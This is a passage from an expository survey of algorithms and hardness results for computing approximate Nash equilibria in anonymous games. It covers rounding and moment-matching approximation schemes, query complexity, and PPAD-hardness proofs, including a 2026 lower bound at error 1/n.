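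The approximating distributions cause a further difficulty. The Poisson distribution and the normal distribution, or bell curve, both have versions that describe several counts at once. The Poisson version is inaccurate for strategies that players choose with large probabilities, and the normal version is inaccurate for those they choose with small ones. A single game can contain both kinds of strategy, and Daskalakis and Papadimitriou knew of no approximation that handled both together.

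They avoid the problem by rewriting every mixture as a series of fair coin tosses followed by a choice between two strategies. Suppose a player stays at home with probability 0.1, goes to the café with probability 0.6 and to the cinema with probability 0.3. She can produce these probabilities as follows.

| Coin | Home | Café | Cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.2 | 0.8 | – |
| Tails | – | 0.4 | 0.6 |

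The café's overall probability is half of 0.8 plus half of 0.4, which is 0.6 as required. With more strategies, we repeat the step, and the coin tosses form a tree that ends in at most s − 1 two-way choices. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou call this the trickle-down process.

They then group the players whose trees have the same form, and round the two-way choices within each group almost as in the two-strategy case. The rounding leaves the coins fair and changes only the final choices. It preserves the sum of the probabilities only for the whole group, but the coins send a random part of the group to each two-way choice. They therefore give the original and the rounded players the same coin tosses, so that the same players arrive at each choice in both versions. They then show that, with high probability, the sums for those players are also close enough.

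The resulting theorem uses multiples of 1/(2ˢz), where the whole number z sets the fineness of the grid. The distribution of the histogram moves by at most order f(s) × log z / z^(1/5), again whatever the number of players. The function f depends only on the number of strategies, but it grows extremely fast because the errors of the separate groups add up, and the bound on the number of groups is already about 3.8 million for three strategies. The error also falls more slowly as the grid gets finer than it did with two strategies. Halving it takes a z more than 32 times as large with three or more strategies, compared with four times as many grid points with two.

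The algorithm is the same as before, with more options on each player's list. For three strategies and an error of 0.1, the exponent of n in the running time is about 5 × 10²⁰, even with f(s) set to 1. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou acknowledge that the exponent makes the algorithm unrealistic for any reasonable ε, but they value it as evidence that a large class of common games escapes the hardness results for Nash equilibria. At the time, nobody knew whether exact equilibria of these games were hard to find. *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (2016) reports a later proof that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for five strategies when ε is exponentially small. *Approximate Nash equilibria in anonymous games* (2015) presented the approximation schemes to economists in the *Journal of Economic Theory*.

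Daskalakis and Papadimitriou also use the rounding theorem to obtain a PTAS for threat points, for any fixed number of strategies. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold her when she responds as well as she can. In a repeated game, players can keep her to an agreement by threatening to punish her in this way. To compute the threat point for two strategies, we choose the others' probabilities to minimize the larger of her two expected payoffs. This problem is not convex, so a search that improves the probabilities step by step can get stuck at a poor solution. But since her payoffs depend only on the count, the others can restrict their probabilities to a grid with little loss, and an algorithm needs to try only the histograms over that grid.

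### Few randomizers or one shared mixture

Both algorithms search blindly through the rounded mixtures, so the error determines the power to which n is raised. Daskalakis (2008), in *An Efficient PTAS for Two-Strategy Anonymous Games*, shows that with two strategies we can restrict the search much further. For every whole number k, there is a well-supported equilibrium with error of order 1/k that has one of two forms:

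- at most k³ players randomize, each with a probability that is a multiple of 1/k², or
- any number of players randomize, but they all use the same probability, which is a multiple of 1/(kn).

All other players use pure strategies.

The proof again starts from an exact equilibrium and alters it in two stages. The first stage rounds every probability strictly between 0 and 1/k to one of those two values, keeping the sum of these probabilities nearly the same. By the Poisson argument, this changes the distribution of the count by at most order 1/k. Probabilities just below 1 are rounded in the same way. Every player who still randomizes then has a probability between 1/k and 1 − 1/k.

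If there are fewer than k³ of these players, the 2007 lemma rounds their probabilities to multiples of 1/k², again with an error of order 1/k. If there are at least k³, the variance of the count is at least k³ × (1/k) × (1 − 1/k) = k² − k, so its standard deviation is about k or more. A translated Poisson distribution then approximates the distribution of the count with an error of order 1/k. The translated Poisson depends only on the mean and variance, so any other group whose count has nearly the same mean and variance will produce nearly the same distribution.

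We can therefore look for a group in which everyone uses the same probability. If the current probabilities are pᵢ, the group should have (Σpᵢ)²/Σpᵢ² players, rounded up, and their shared probability is Σpᵢ divided by that number. For example, suppose fifty people go with probability 0.8 and fifty with probability 0.4. The probabilities sum to 60 and their squares sum to 40, so 3,600/40 = 90 people go with probability 60/90 = 2/3 and the other ten stay at home.

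| | Mean number who go | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty at 0.8, fifty at 0.4 | 60 | 50 × 0.16 + 50 × 0.24 = 20 |
| Ninety at 2/3, ten at home | 60 | 90 × 2/9 = 20 |

The total variation distance between the two distributions is less than 0.01. We can tell ten people to stay at home, even though they used to go fairly often, because a player who randomizes in an exact equilibrium is indifferent between her strategies. As long as the distribution of the others' choices hardly changes, staying at home remains nearly as good for her as going.

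The algorithm searches for each form separately. To find an equilibrium with a shared mixture, it tries every combination of the shared probability, the number of players who use it and the number who always go, about kn³ cases in all. To find one with few randomizers, it tries every histogram of at most k³ players over the multiples of 1/k², combined with every possible number of other players who always go. In each case, it uses a network flow to assign the players to the available places.

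The running time is now a polynomial in n times 1/ε to a power of order 1/ε², and the degree of the polynomial does not depend on ε. This makes the algorithm an efficient PTAS, but not an FPTAS, which would also have to run in time polynomial in 1/ε.

The improvement appears only in very large games. With ε = 0.1 and constants of 1, k = 10, so "few" means up to 1,000 players. In a game with a hundred players, that limit excludes nothing, and the second search covers the same 9 × 10⁵⁸ histograms as the 2007 algorithm. With a million players, the 2007 algorithm has about 10⁴⁴² cases to test, while Daskalakis's bound is about 4 × 10¹⁵⁶ cases for few randomizers and 10¹⁹ for a shared mixture. Doubling the population to two million multiplies the 2007 count by about 10³⁰, but the bound for few randomizers only by 2 and the bound for a shared mixture only by 8.

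Almost all of the remaining computation goes into listing the possible mixtures of the few players who randomize. In his dissertation, Daskalakis suggests that a more detailed description of near-equilibria might allow faster algorithms, perhaps even an FPTAS. *On Oblivious PTAS's for Nash Equilibrium* (2011) reduces the exponent of 1/ε in the running time from order 1/ε² to order log²(1/ε) by guessing a few moments of the players' probabilities, such as their sum and the sum of their squares, instead of their full histogram.

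## Faster algorithms and smaller errors, 2009 to 2017

The first approximation schemes test a huge number of lists of rounded probabilities, many of which give almost the same distribution for the number of people who go. An algorithm could save time by testing only one list from each group of near-duplicates. From 2009 on, researchers worked out how many groups there are, then found that a much shorter search is enough for errors slightly above 1/n.

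### Covers

When n people decide independently whether to go to the café, the distribution of the number of guests depends on their n probabilities of going. A cover with error ε is a finite family of distributions such that every possible distribution of the number of guests is within total variation distance ε of some member of the family. The cover is proper if each member is itself a possible distribution of the number of guests. In *Sparse Covers for Sums of Indicators*, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2013) explain that games need proper covers because a normal or Poisson distribution may be an excellent approximation but does not give anyone a mixed strategy to play. They also prove that the distribution of the number of guests determines the n probabilities but not who has which, so each member of a proper cover amounts to an unordered list of n probabilities.

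A small cover leads to a fast algorithm because we can treat each member as a guess at how the count behaves in equilibrium. For each guess, we work out which mixed strategies are nearly best responses for each player. We then check whether the players can choose from these strategies in a way that reproduces the guess. We do this once for each member of the cover.

Each player responds to how many of the other players choose each action. Because this count excludes the player's own choice, each player faces a slightly different distribution. Guessing these distributions separately for a hundred players from a cover with a million members would mean trying 10⁶⁰⁰ combinations. In *A Size-Free CLT for Poisson Multinomials and its Applications*, Daskalakis, De and colleagues (2015) instead guess one distribution for the whole group and correct it for each player.

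The two forms of equilibrium that Daskalakis found in 2008, one with few randomizers and one with a shared mixture, already give a cover. *Sparse Covers* supplies the missing constant by showing that the distance is at most 41/k when up to k³ people may randomize. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 with this bound takes a k of 410, which allows up to about 69 million people to randomize in the first form.

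### Matching power sums

Most of the 2008 cover consists of lists with few randomizers. In *On Oblivious PTAS's for Nash Equilibrium*, first presented in 2009, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou show that nearly all of these lists are redundant. They compare lists by their power sums, which are the sums of the probabilities, of their squares, of their cubes and so on. Here are three lists for four people.

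| Probabilities of going | 0 go | 1 goes | 2 go | 3 go | 4 go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.16, 0.28, 0.44 | 0.3387 | 0.4623 | 0.1793 | 0.0197 | 0 |
| 0.04, 0.08, 0.36, 0.40 | 0.3391 | 0.4605 | 0.1820 | 0.0179 | 0.0005 |
| 0.22 for everyone | 0.3702 | 0.4176 | 0.1767 | 0.0332 | 0.0023 |

The probabilities in each list add up to 0.88. The first two lists also have the same sum of squares, 0.2976, and the same sum of cubes, 0.111232. The total variation distance is about 0.004 between the first two distributions and about 0.047 between the first and the third.

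The distribution for four people depends on only four quantities: the sum of the probabilities, the sum of the products of all pairs, the sum of the products of all triples, and the product of all four. The first three power sums determine the first three quantities. The first two lists can therefore differ only in the product of all four, which is 0 for the first list and about 0.0005 for the second.

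With more people, more quantities remain free, but they matter less and less. If all probabilities are at most 1/2 and the first d power sums agree, the distance is at most

13 × (d + 1)^(1/4) × 2^(−(d+1)/2),

however many people there are. This is the constant from the 2013 paper; the original one was 20. Two more matching power sums roughly halve the bound, which first drops below 0.1 at d = 16. To prove it, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou write each distribution as a binomial distribution plus a series of corrections. The first d power sums determine the early terms, so these cancel when we compare the two distributions, and the remaining terms shrink exponentially. For people whose probability of going exceeds 1/2, we apply the theorem to their probability of staying.

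The cover now needs only one list for each combination of power sums. For a distance of 0.2, we can take k = 410 and match 18 power sums for the people below 1/2 and 18 for those above. This reduces the bound on the number of lists with few randomizers from about 10 to the power 1.3 million to about 10 to the power 2,070, ignoring a factor of about n in both. No computer could search either number of lists, but the second bound grows much more slowly as the error shrinks.

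The algorithm, Moment Search, guesses power sums instead of lists. It first guesses how many players always stay, always go, mix with a probability up to 1/2, or mix with a higher one. It then guesses the power sums of the two mixing groups, 35 for each group if ε = 0.1. For every player, it finds the rounded probabilities that would be nearly best responses if the other players' power sums made up the rest of the guessed totals. It then uses dynamic programming to pick one of these probabilities for each player so that the totals match the guesses.

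Matching the power sums determines each player's possible gain from deviating only to within ε/4. The algorithm therefore uses a grid fine enough to contain an equilibrium with error ε/2, and accepts any strategy for which the estimated gain from deviating is at most 3ε/4. It never rejects the equilibrium on the grid, and whatever it returns has a true error of at most ε. The running time is a polynomial in n multiplied by (1/ε)^O(log²(1/ε)). This dependence on 1/ε is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only as a power of a logarithm.

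### Oblivious algorithms

An oblivious algorithm uses the payoffs only to test candidate solutions, not to choose them. For an anonymous game, each candidate is a list of probabilities not yet assigned to players, and the algorithm checks whether they can be assigned in a way that gives an approximate equilibrium. The algorithms of 2007 and 2008 all work this way.

*On Oblivious PTAS's for Nash Equilibrium* contains a lower bound on the number of candidates such algorithms need, even if they choose candidates at random. If this number is polynomial in n for fixed ε, it must grow with 1/ε at least as fast as 2 to a power of order (1/ε)^(1/3). The bound holds for games with two strategies and three types of player.

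The proof builds a game around any given list of probabilities. Suppose the list is 0.2 for Ann, 0.5 for Ben and 0.8 for Cleo. Before rescaling, a neighbour who goes gets a payoff equal to the number of other neighbours who go. A neighbour who stays at home gets the number of others expected to go under the list, which is 1.3 for Ann, 1.0 for Ben and 0.7 for Cleo. If all three follow the list, each is indifferent between going and staying. Two extra players, each of a separate type, have payoffs that keep the neighbours' probabilities adding up to 1.5. If Ben goes with probability 0.6, the other two probabilities add up to 0.9, so he would rather stay at home and get 1.0. Every approximate equilibrium must therefore be close to the list.

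Daskalakis and Papadimitriou choose exponentially many lists so far apart that no two of the games share an approximate equilibrium, even if we ignore the names. Any fixed way of drawing candidates therefore has a tiny chance of success on at least one game. They prove a similar bound for two-player games, which rules out the oblivious PTAS they had spent some time trying to find there.

The bound does not apply to Moment Search because the algorithm uses the payoffs before it has a complete list of strategies. A small cover alone would not be enough, because a list can have the right distribution and still contain probabilities that no player would accept. The algorithm keeps only the power sums of the guessed list and builds a new list from strategies that suit the players.

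### More than two strategies

With three or more strategies, the running time of the 2008 scheme still had 1/ε in the exponent of n. Two teams independently removed it in papers from 2015 and 2016.

Daskalakis, De, Kamath and Tzamos use a central limit theorem, which describes when a sum of many independent choices is close to a normal distribution. Suppose the histogram has a standard deviation of at least σ in every direction, where a direction is any weighted combination of the counts that can vary. Its distribution is then close to a rounded normal distribution with the same averages, variances and covariances. Gregory and Paul Valiant had proved a bound on the distance that grew slowly with the number of players, and asked whether this growth was necessary. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the distance is at most a constant times s^(7/2)/σ^(1/10), which does not depend on the number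 of players.

The theorem lets an algorithm divide the players into two groups. The first is large and random enough that only its averages and covariances matter. The second is small, with a size that depends on s and ε but not on n, and the algorithm describes it in more detail. Dynamic programming then finds strategies that fit both descriptions and suit the players.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, in *The Fourier Transform of Poisson Multinomial Distributions and Its Algorithmic Applications*, start from the Fourier transform, which rewrites a distribution as a combination of waves of different frequencies. The transform for a group of independent players is the product of the players' transforms. At frequency 0.1, the transform has size 0.951 for one fair coin and 0.951¹⁰⁰, or about 0.007, for a hundred coins. So when many players randomize, almost the whole transform lies in a small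 region near frequency zero. Two distributions are close if their transforms nearly agree there.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over players, which a few generalized power sums approximate well. This gives a more robust version of moment matching, in which the sums need to agree only approximately. It also gives a sharper central limit theorem, with an error that shrinks almost as fast as 1/σ. Halving the error takes roughly four times the variance, compared with about a million times under the other team's bound.

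The table compares the running times for s strategies, leaving out constant factors in the exponents. Here f(s) is the fast-growing function from the 2008 theorem.

| Algorithm | Power of n | Additional factor |
|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2008 | 2^(s²) × (f(s)/ε)^(6s) | None |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | s² | 2 to the power s^(5s) × log^(s+2)(1/ε) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | s³ | 1/ε to the power (s³ × log(s/ε) / log log(s/ε))^(s−1), and a power of s |

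For three strategies, the power of n no longer depends on ε. But the second row also has a factor of 2 whose exponent is about 14 million times log⁵(1/ε), so the algorithm remains a theoretical result.

Both teams also prove that much smaller covers do not exist. For more than two strategies and small ε, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that every cover has at least

n^(c₁s) × (1/ε)^[(c₂ × log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε))^(s−1)]

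members when n is large enough, where c₁ is a constant and c₂ depends only on s. No algorithm that searches a whole cover can therefore be an FPTAS. They obtain the bound by constructing many distributions that all differ in at least one low power sum, and then showing that each such difference keeps the distributions apart.

If the error is 1/n, or any other fixed power of 1/n, the new algorithms take quasi-polynomial time in n. Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that finding equilibria with such errors is not PPAD-hard unless every problem in PPAD has a quasi-polynomial algorithm. By contrast, finding equilibria with errors of this kind is PPAD-hard for two-player games with many strategies.

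### Reading only part of the table

A two-strategy game with a million players has two trillion payoffs in its short table. Goldberg and Turchetta avoid reading them all by letting an algorithm query payoffs as needed, and they count the queries. A single-payoff query specifies a player, a strategy and a histogram of the opponents' strategies. An all-players query specifies only a strategy and a histogram, returns everyone's payoffs, and counts as n single-payoff queries.

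An algorithm could also name a complete combination of strategies and learn what each player earns, as in the query model for general games. This can take many more queries than using all-players queries. Suppose everyone gets 1/2 for going and 0 for staying, except that one unknown player gets 1 for staying if all the others go. To find that player, the algorithm has to test players one at a time, having each stay while the others go, which takes about n queries. A single all-players query for "stay, when all the others go" identifies the player.

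An algorithm that looks for an exact equilibrium cannot skip many payoffs. In one of Goldberg and Turchetta's games, half the players want to be in the majority and half in the minority, and each player's payoff from the first strategy changes linearly with the number of others who choose it. At least n/2 players must randomize in every exact equilibrium. That number can then take many values, and changing a randomizing player's payoff at any of them could mean she is no longer indifferent between her strategies. The algorithm may therefore have to check on the order of n² payoffs, a fixed share of the whole table.

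They found a randomized algorithm that computes approximate equilibria from only n^(3/2) payoffs, up to logarithmic factors. It makes every player randomize a little, so that expected payoffs change gradually as other players change their strategies. Suppose 10,000 people are deciding whether to go to a café, and going is worth 1 if at most 5,000 others go and 0 otherwise. One extra guest can change the payoff from 1 to 0. But if everyone does the opposite of what they intended with probability 0.1, the number of guests has a standard deviation of about 30, so one more person who intends to go changes the expected payoff by at most about 0.01.

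Games with gradual payoffs have approximate pure equilibria, and a binary search finds one when there are two strategies. The algorithm looks for a number x such that more than x people want to go when x others intend to, but at most x + 1 want to go when x + 1 others intend to. It then chooses x or x + 1 people who will intend to go. Those whose preference changes between these two cases are nearly indifferent. The algorithm estimates the averaged payoffs by drawing random counts and looking up the original payoff for each.

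If ζ is the probability of doing the opposite and δ the sampling error, the total error is of order

ζ + δ + 1/(ζ√n).

More forced randomness smooths the payoffs but further reduces what the players earn. Setting ζ and δ to n^(−1/4) balances the terms and gives an error of order n^(−1/4), with success probability at least 3/4. This was the first polynomial-time algorithm for anonymous games whose error shrinks as a power of n. For a million players, n^(−1/4) is about 0.03 and n^(3/2) is a billion, though logarithmic factors and constants add considerably to the number of queries. The equilibrium is not well supported, because players must occasionally use even a terrible strategy.

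Goldberg and Turchetta also prove that finding a well-supported equilibrium takes at least on the order of log n all-players queries, for any error below 1. In their hard games, half the players belong to the first group, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. Coin tosses determine what each group wants, given what the larger groups do. A query about a particular count is useful only up to the first group whose choice does not match that count, so each query reveals the choices of at most two more groups on average. Their algorithm uses about √n all-players queries, which leaves a large gap between the upper and lower bounds.

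In self-anonymous games with two strategies, an approximate equilibrium with moderate error can be found without any queries. If everyone tosses a fair coin, no player can gain more than about 0.87/√(n − 1) by deviating, or 0.087 with 101 players. This is because going instead of staying raises the total by only one, and neighbouring totals are almost equally likely. Goldberg and Turchetta turn every two-strategy anonymous game into a self-anonymous one in which all gains from deviating are 2n times smaller. An FPTAS for self-anonymous games, which would allow much smaller errors, would therefore give one for all two-strategy anonymous games.

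### Errors close to 1/n

In *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies*, Yu Cheng, Ilias Diakonikolas and Alistair Stewart combine forced randomness with moment matching. For every fixed α > 0 and every fixed number of strategies, they find an equilibrium with error n^(−1+α) in polynomial time.

They first show that every anonymous game has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which all players use every strategy with probability at least ε/(s − 1). By Nash's theorem, a modified game in which each player's choice goes wrong with probability ε has an exact equilibrium. If the players behave the same way in the original game, each can gain at most ε by avoiding mistakes.

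With two strategies, the variance of the count in this equilibrium is at least nε(1 − ε). If ε = n^(−c) for some c below 1, the variance grows roughly as n^(1−c). A larger variance blurs the finer details of the distribution, which the higher power sums describe. So for large n, two distributions with this much variance are close if their power sums nearly agree up to order (2 + 2c)/(1 − c).

| Error | Highest power sum needed |
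|---|---|
| n^(−1/4) | 3 |
| n^(−1/2) | 6 |
| n^(−3/4) | 14 |
| n^(−0.9) | 38 |
| n^(−0.99) | 398 |

For fixed c, the number of power sums stays the same as n grows, and each needs only polynomially many guesses, so the algorithm can search all combinations in polynomial time. Without the extra variance, it would need on the order of log(1/ε) power sums, a number that grows with n. However, the running time is n to the power s^(O(1/(1−c))), which grows extremely fast as c approaches 1. At an error of 1/n, the guaranteed variance no longer grows with n, and the distributions that make large covers necessary satisfy the same condition.

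The paper also gives a faster method with a larger error. Each player uses one main strategy with probability 1 − δ and divides the remaining δ evenly among the others. The sharper central limit theorem shows that an opponent's switch then changes payoffs by about 1/√(nδ). Choosing δ of order n^(−1/3) gives an error of order n^(−1/3) for fixed s, up to logarithmic factors. The running time is about n^(s+1). However, the error contains a factor of s^(11/3), which is about 56 for three strategies. Even if all other factors were 1, an error of 0.1 would require about 180 million players.

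A polynomial-time algorithm that found equilibria with error below 1/n, namely n^(−1−α) for some fixed α > 0, would solve the whole problem. Moving all players' probability from bad strategies to best responses, as for Ann at the café, turns an equilibrium with error ε²/(4n) into a well-supported ε-equilibrium. The algorithm would therefore give well-supported equilibria with error 2n^(−α/2).

This error shrinks as players join, so we can reduce it for a small game by adding dummy players. A dummy gets 1 for staying home and 0 for going, and the original players ignore the dummies. With α = 1, an error of 0.01 requires 40,000 players, so a game with ten players needs 39,990 dummies. In a well-supported equilibrium, every dummy stays home for certain, so we can remove them without changing anyone's incentives. In an ordinary approximate equilibrium, each dummy could go with probability 0.01,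 which would add about 400 guests on average and change the original players' incentives.

The number of dummies is polynomial in 1/ε for any fixed α, so the assumed algorithm would yield an FPTAS. Cheng, Diakonikolas and Stewart thought it plausible that none exists and that errors below 1/n require quasi-polynomial time, but had no proof. In 2026, Liu proved a lower bound of this kind for error 1/n and three strategies, under a standard assumption about PPAD.

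## Hardness results, 2015 to 2026

In 2009 Daskalakis and Papadimitriou conjectured that finding exact equilibria of anonymous games is PPAD-hard even when the number of strategies is fixed. The proof took until 2015 because payoffs that depend only on counts give little control over individual players. A 2026 result extended hardness to errors as large as 1/n, the limit of the known polynomial-time algorithms.

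### Announcing an identity

Adding enough strategies can make any game anonymous. Suppose Cleo wants to go to the café only if Ann goes, so the game is not anonymous. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's construction replaces "go" and "stay" with six strategies: "I am Ann and I go", "I am Ann and I stay", and the same for Ben and Cleo. A player who claims to be someone else gets −1, which is worse than anything she could get by telling the truth. In equilibrium everyone tells the truth, so the histogram of strategies shows who went. Cleo's payoff now depends only on her own strategy and the histogram, but she can still respond to Ann's choice.

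The construction multiplies the number of strategies by the number of players, so a game with 100 players and two strategies each becomes one with 200 strategies. The new game's short table needs about 2 × 10⁸⁵ numbers, while the original game's explicit table needs only about 10³².

A family of hard games must have either many players or many strategies, and the construction turns both kinds into anonymous games with many strategies. It therefore does not show how hard it is to find an equilibrium when, for example, a thousand players have three strategies each.

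### What counts reveal about one player

Hardness proofs for other games use gadgets that force relations between individual players' probabilities, such as making Ben's equal to Ann's. In an anonymous game, Cleo's expected payoffs stay the same if Ann and Ben exchange their mixed strategies, so no payoff function can single out Ann.

Xi Chen, David Durfee and Anthi Orfanou first tried to build gadgets, but they report in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2015) that some of the gadgets they needed cannot exist. For example, no anonymous game with four players and two strategies has exactly this set of equilibria: players 1 and 2 play the first strategy with the same probability, players 3 and 4 play it with another shared probability, and each of the two probabilities can take any value in some range.

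The distribution of a count contains more information than its average. With two opponents, the average number who go is the sum of their probabilities of going. If Cleo gets 1 when both go and 0 otherwise, her expected payoff is the product of those probabilities. The sum and the product determine the two probabilities, but not which opponent has which. The probabilities are the solutions of z² − (sum) × z + (product) = 0. In Liu's example, either both opponents go with probability 1/2, or one always goes and the other never does. The sum is 1 in both cases, but the product is 1/4 in the first and 0 in the second.

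A proof can get around this by keeping each player's probability close to a unique reference value that serves as a label. The players must have an incentive to stay near their labels, but their probabilities must still be able to vary enough to encode a variable.

### Labels on geometric scales

Chen, Durfee and Orfanou solved both problems for games with seven strategies. They proved that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete when ε = 2^(−nᶜ), for any fixed c > 0.

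The construction starts from a game called the radix game, which has several main players, two helpers Q and R, and a whole number N as a parameter. In its only equilibrium, the i-th main player chooses a strategy s with probability 1/Nⁱ. With N = 10, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, like the place values of a decimal number.

Let κ be the product of all these target probabilities. Main player i gets κ from s, plus 1/Nⁱ if all the other main players also choose s. Her alternative, t, gives her 2 if R chooses a strategy r₁ and 0 otherwise. The helpers' incentives ensure that the probability of R choosing r₁ equals the probability of all the main players choosing s together.

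With three main players and N = 10, κ = 10⁻⁶. The probability that players 1 and 3 both choose s is 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴. Player 2's expected payoff from s is therefore 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁶, which equals her payoff from t. If the probability that all three choose s were below κ, at least one player would be below her target. She would then strictly prefer s and choose it every time, which contradicts her being below the target. A similar argument rules out a probability above κ.

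To make R behave as required, Q bets either that all the main players choose s or that R chooses r₁. R tries to guess Q's bet, and chooses r₁ if it guesses that Q bet on the main players. If R chose r₁ too often, Q would always bet on R, and R would then never choose r₁. If R chose r₁ too rarely, Q would always bet on the main players, and R would then always choose r₁.

To store a variable, the proof splits s into two copies, s₁ and s₂. Each player's incentives still fix the total probability of the copies at about 1/Nⁱ, which is her label, but she can divide that probability between them freely. The division stores a number between 0 and 1. The game has seven strategies in total, made up of the two copies, t, and two strategies for each of the two helpers.

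The numbers to be stored come from a polymatrix game with two strategies per player, whose near-equilibria are PPAD-hard to find. Each main player represents one polymatrix player, and small changes to her payoffs from s₁ and s₂ give her that player's incentives. These changes require a payoff table whose expected value is close to a chosen opponent's probability of playing s₁.

Suppose N is 1,000 and the observer has two opponents. Opponent 1 plays s₁ with probability 6 × 10⁻⁴ and s₂ with probability 4 × 10⁻⁴. Opponent 2 plays them with probabilities 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 7 × 10⁻⁷. We want to use the counts to recover opponent 2's probability of playing s₁.

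| Opponents' choices | Probability |
|---|---|
| One plays s₁ and nobody plays s₂ | 6.003 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Both play s₁ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One plays s₁ and the other s₂ | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Almost all of the probability in the top row comes from opponent 1. We add twice the middle row to the bottom row, multiply by N, and subtract the top row divided by N. This gives 9 × 10⁻⁷ − 6.003 × 10⁻⁷ = 2.997 × 10⁻⁷, very close to the 3 × 10⁻⁷ we wanted. The method works because the labels are known in advance, so opponent 1's contributions nearly cancel.

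The weights in such formulas grow quickly for players with smaller labels, so the proof must scale down the payoffs. It sets N to 2ⁿ for n main players and allows an error of only 2^(−n⁶), which is 2^(−1,000,000) for ten main players. Adding dummy players makes this error less extreme relative to the size of the game. If they bring the total to a million players, the same error is 2⁻ⁿ, where n now counts all players. In this way, Chen, Durfee and Orfanou reach 2^(−nᶜ) for every fixed c > 0.

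In *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies*, Cheng, Diakonikolas and Stewart later noticed that three of the seven strategies can be merged into one, leaving five.

The theorem does not rule out an FPTAS, which may take exponential time when ε is 2⁻ⁿ because its running time can grow with 1/ε. Chen, Durfee and Orfanou thought that an FPTAS for two strategies was "certainly a possibility". They saw no clear way to extend their proof to errors such as 1/n. Even with N = 2, the labels shrink to 2⁻ⁿ, so the proof would need a game in which payoff changes as large as the error barely affect the labels. They considered such a game very unlikely.

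### A lower bound at error 1/n

In a revised paper of October 2026, Liu ruled out an FPTAS for anonymous games with three strategies, assuming the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. Liu takes this hypothesis from work by Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein. An earlier version of the paper already contained results on two strategies and on exact equilibria.

The hypothesis concerns the problem that defines PPAD, which is to find the end of a route in a network of one-way streets. It says that every algorithm needs about 2ᴹ steps in the worst case, where M is the length of the network's description, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Roughly, no shortcut is much faster than following the route to its end. The hypothesis is stronger than the usual assumption that PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm. An algorithm that took 2^(√M) steps would refute the hypothesis but would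 still be far from polynomial.

Under this hypothesis, any deterministic algorithm that finds a 1/n-approximate equilibrium of every anonymous game with three strategies needs time

n^(log^(1−o(1)) n).

The logarithm is base two, and o(1) is a quantity that approaches zero as n grows. The exponent therefore grows almost as fast as log n, whereas a polynomial has a fixed exponent. The bound holds even if every payoff is a multiple of 1/(4n), so the difficulty does not come from payoffs with many digits.

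An FPTAS would reach error 1/n in polynomial time, so the hypothesis rules one out. It also rules one out for any larger fixed number of strategies, since we can add strategies so bad that no well-supported equilibrium uses them. Under the hypothesis, Liu's theorem and the polynomial-time algorithms for errors above 1/n together show that, with three strategies, error n⁻ᵃ is achievable in polynomial time exactly when a is below 1.

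A conventional PPAD-hardness proof could not have given this result. Known algorithms handle error 1/n in quasi-polynomial time, so such a proof would mean that every problem in PPAD can be solved that quickly, which contradicts the hypothesis. Liu instead translates a network of length M into a much larger game, with about 2^(√M) players. If the game has n players, M is about (log n)², so 2ᴹ steps amount to about n^(log n).

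The exact running time is still unknown. For three strategies and error 1/n, the algorithm of Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart has an exponent of order (log n / log log n)², while the exponent in the lower bound is slightly below log n.

### A grid of reference probabilities

The square root in the number of players comes from how Liu arranges the labels. The game has one main player for each of m variables, and m is only slightly larger than M. Each main player chooses among strategies A, B and C. Her probabilities of choosing A and B form a reference point, and a small shift in her probability of choosing A stores her variable.

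The proof needs a payoff table whose expected payoff changes when one chosen player moves slightly from their reference point, but not when any other player does. Designing this table means finding a polynomial H. When the players move slightly, the expected payoff changes by the sum of their displacements, each multiplied by the slope of H at that player's reference point. H must therefore have slope 1 in the direction of A at the chosen player's point and slope 0 at all the others.

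Liu puts the points on a square grid with about √m rows and √m columns. H is then a product of two factors, one that eliminates the other columns and one that eliminates the other rows, so each factor has to vanish at only about √m values. If the points lay on a line, the slope of H would have to be zero at m − 1 of them, so H would need degree at least m. With a hundred variables, Liu's polynomial has degree 37, compared with at least 100 on a line.

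A lower degree allows a smaller game. The polynomial separates nearby reference points by dividing by the small gaps between them, so its coefficients grow exponentially with the degree. Payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, so Liu has to divide the table by a number of about this size, which weakens the players' incentives by the same factor. The incentives must still exceed the permitted error of 1/n, so the game needs a huge number of players, nearly all of them dummies added only to make 1/n small enough.

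The following table shows how this determines the lower bound, ignoring smaller factors.

| | Points on a line | Points on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of the polynomial | m | √m |
| Number of players n | 2^(m log m) | 2^(√m log m) |
| Number of variables m | log n | (log n)² |
| Lower bound 2ᵐ on the time | n | n^(log n) |

A lower bound of about n steps would be worthless, since an algorithm needs more time than that just to read the payoffs.

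### Cubic equations

The table built from H is accurate only for small displacements, and its error grows with the square of the displacement. An algorithm may return any 1/n-approximate equilibrium, so the proof cannot simply assume that the players are close to their reference points. Liu deals with this by making the players' variables satisfy cubic equations,

xᵢ³ = cᵢ + Σⱼ dᵢⱼ xⱼ,

in which the absolute values of the coefficients on the right add up to at most 1.

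Let R be the largest absolute value of any variable, and consider the equation for a variable that attains it. With the error tolerances in the proof, the left side is at least 0.9R³, while the right side is at most the larger of 1 and R, plus 0.1R² + 0.2. At R = 2, these bounds are 7.2 and 2.6, and the gap between them grows with R. So every variable stays below 2 in absolute value, where the quadratic errors are harmless.

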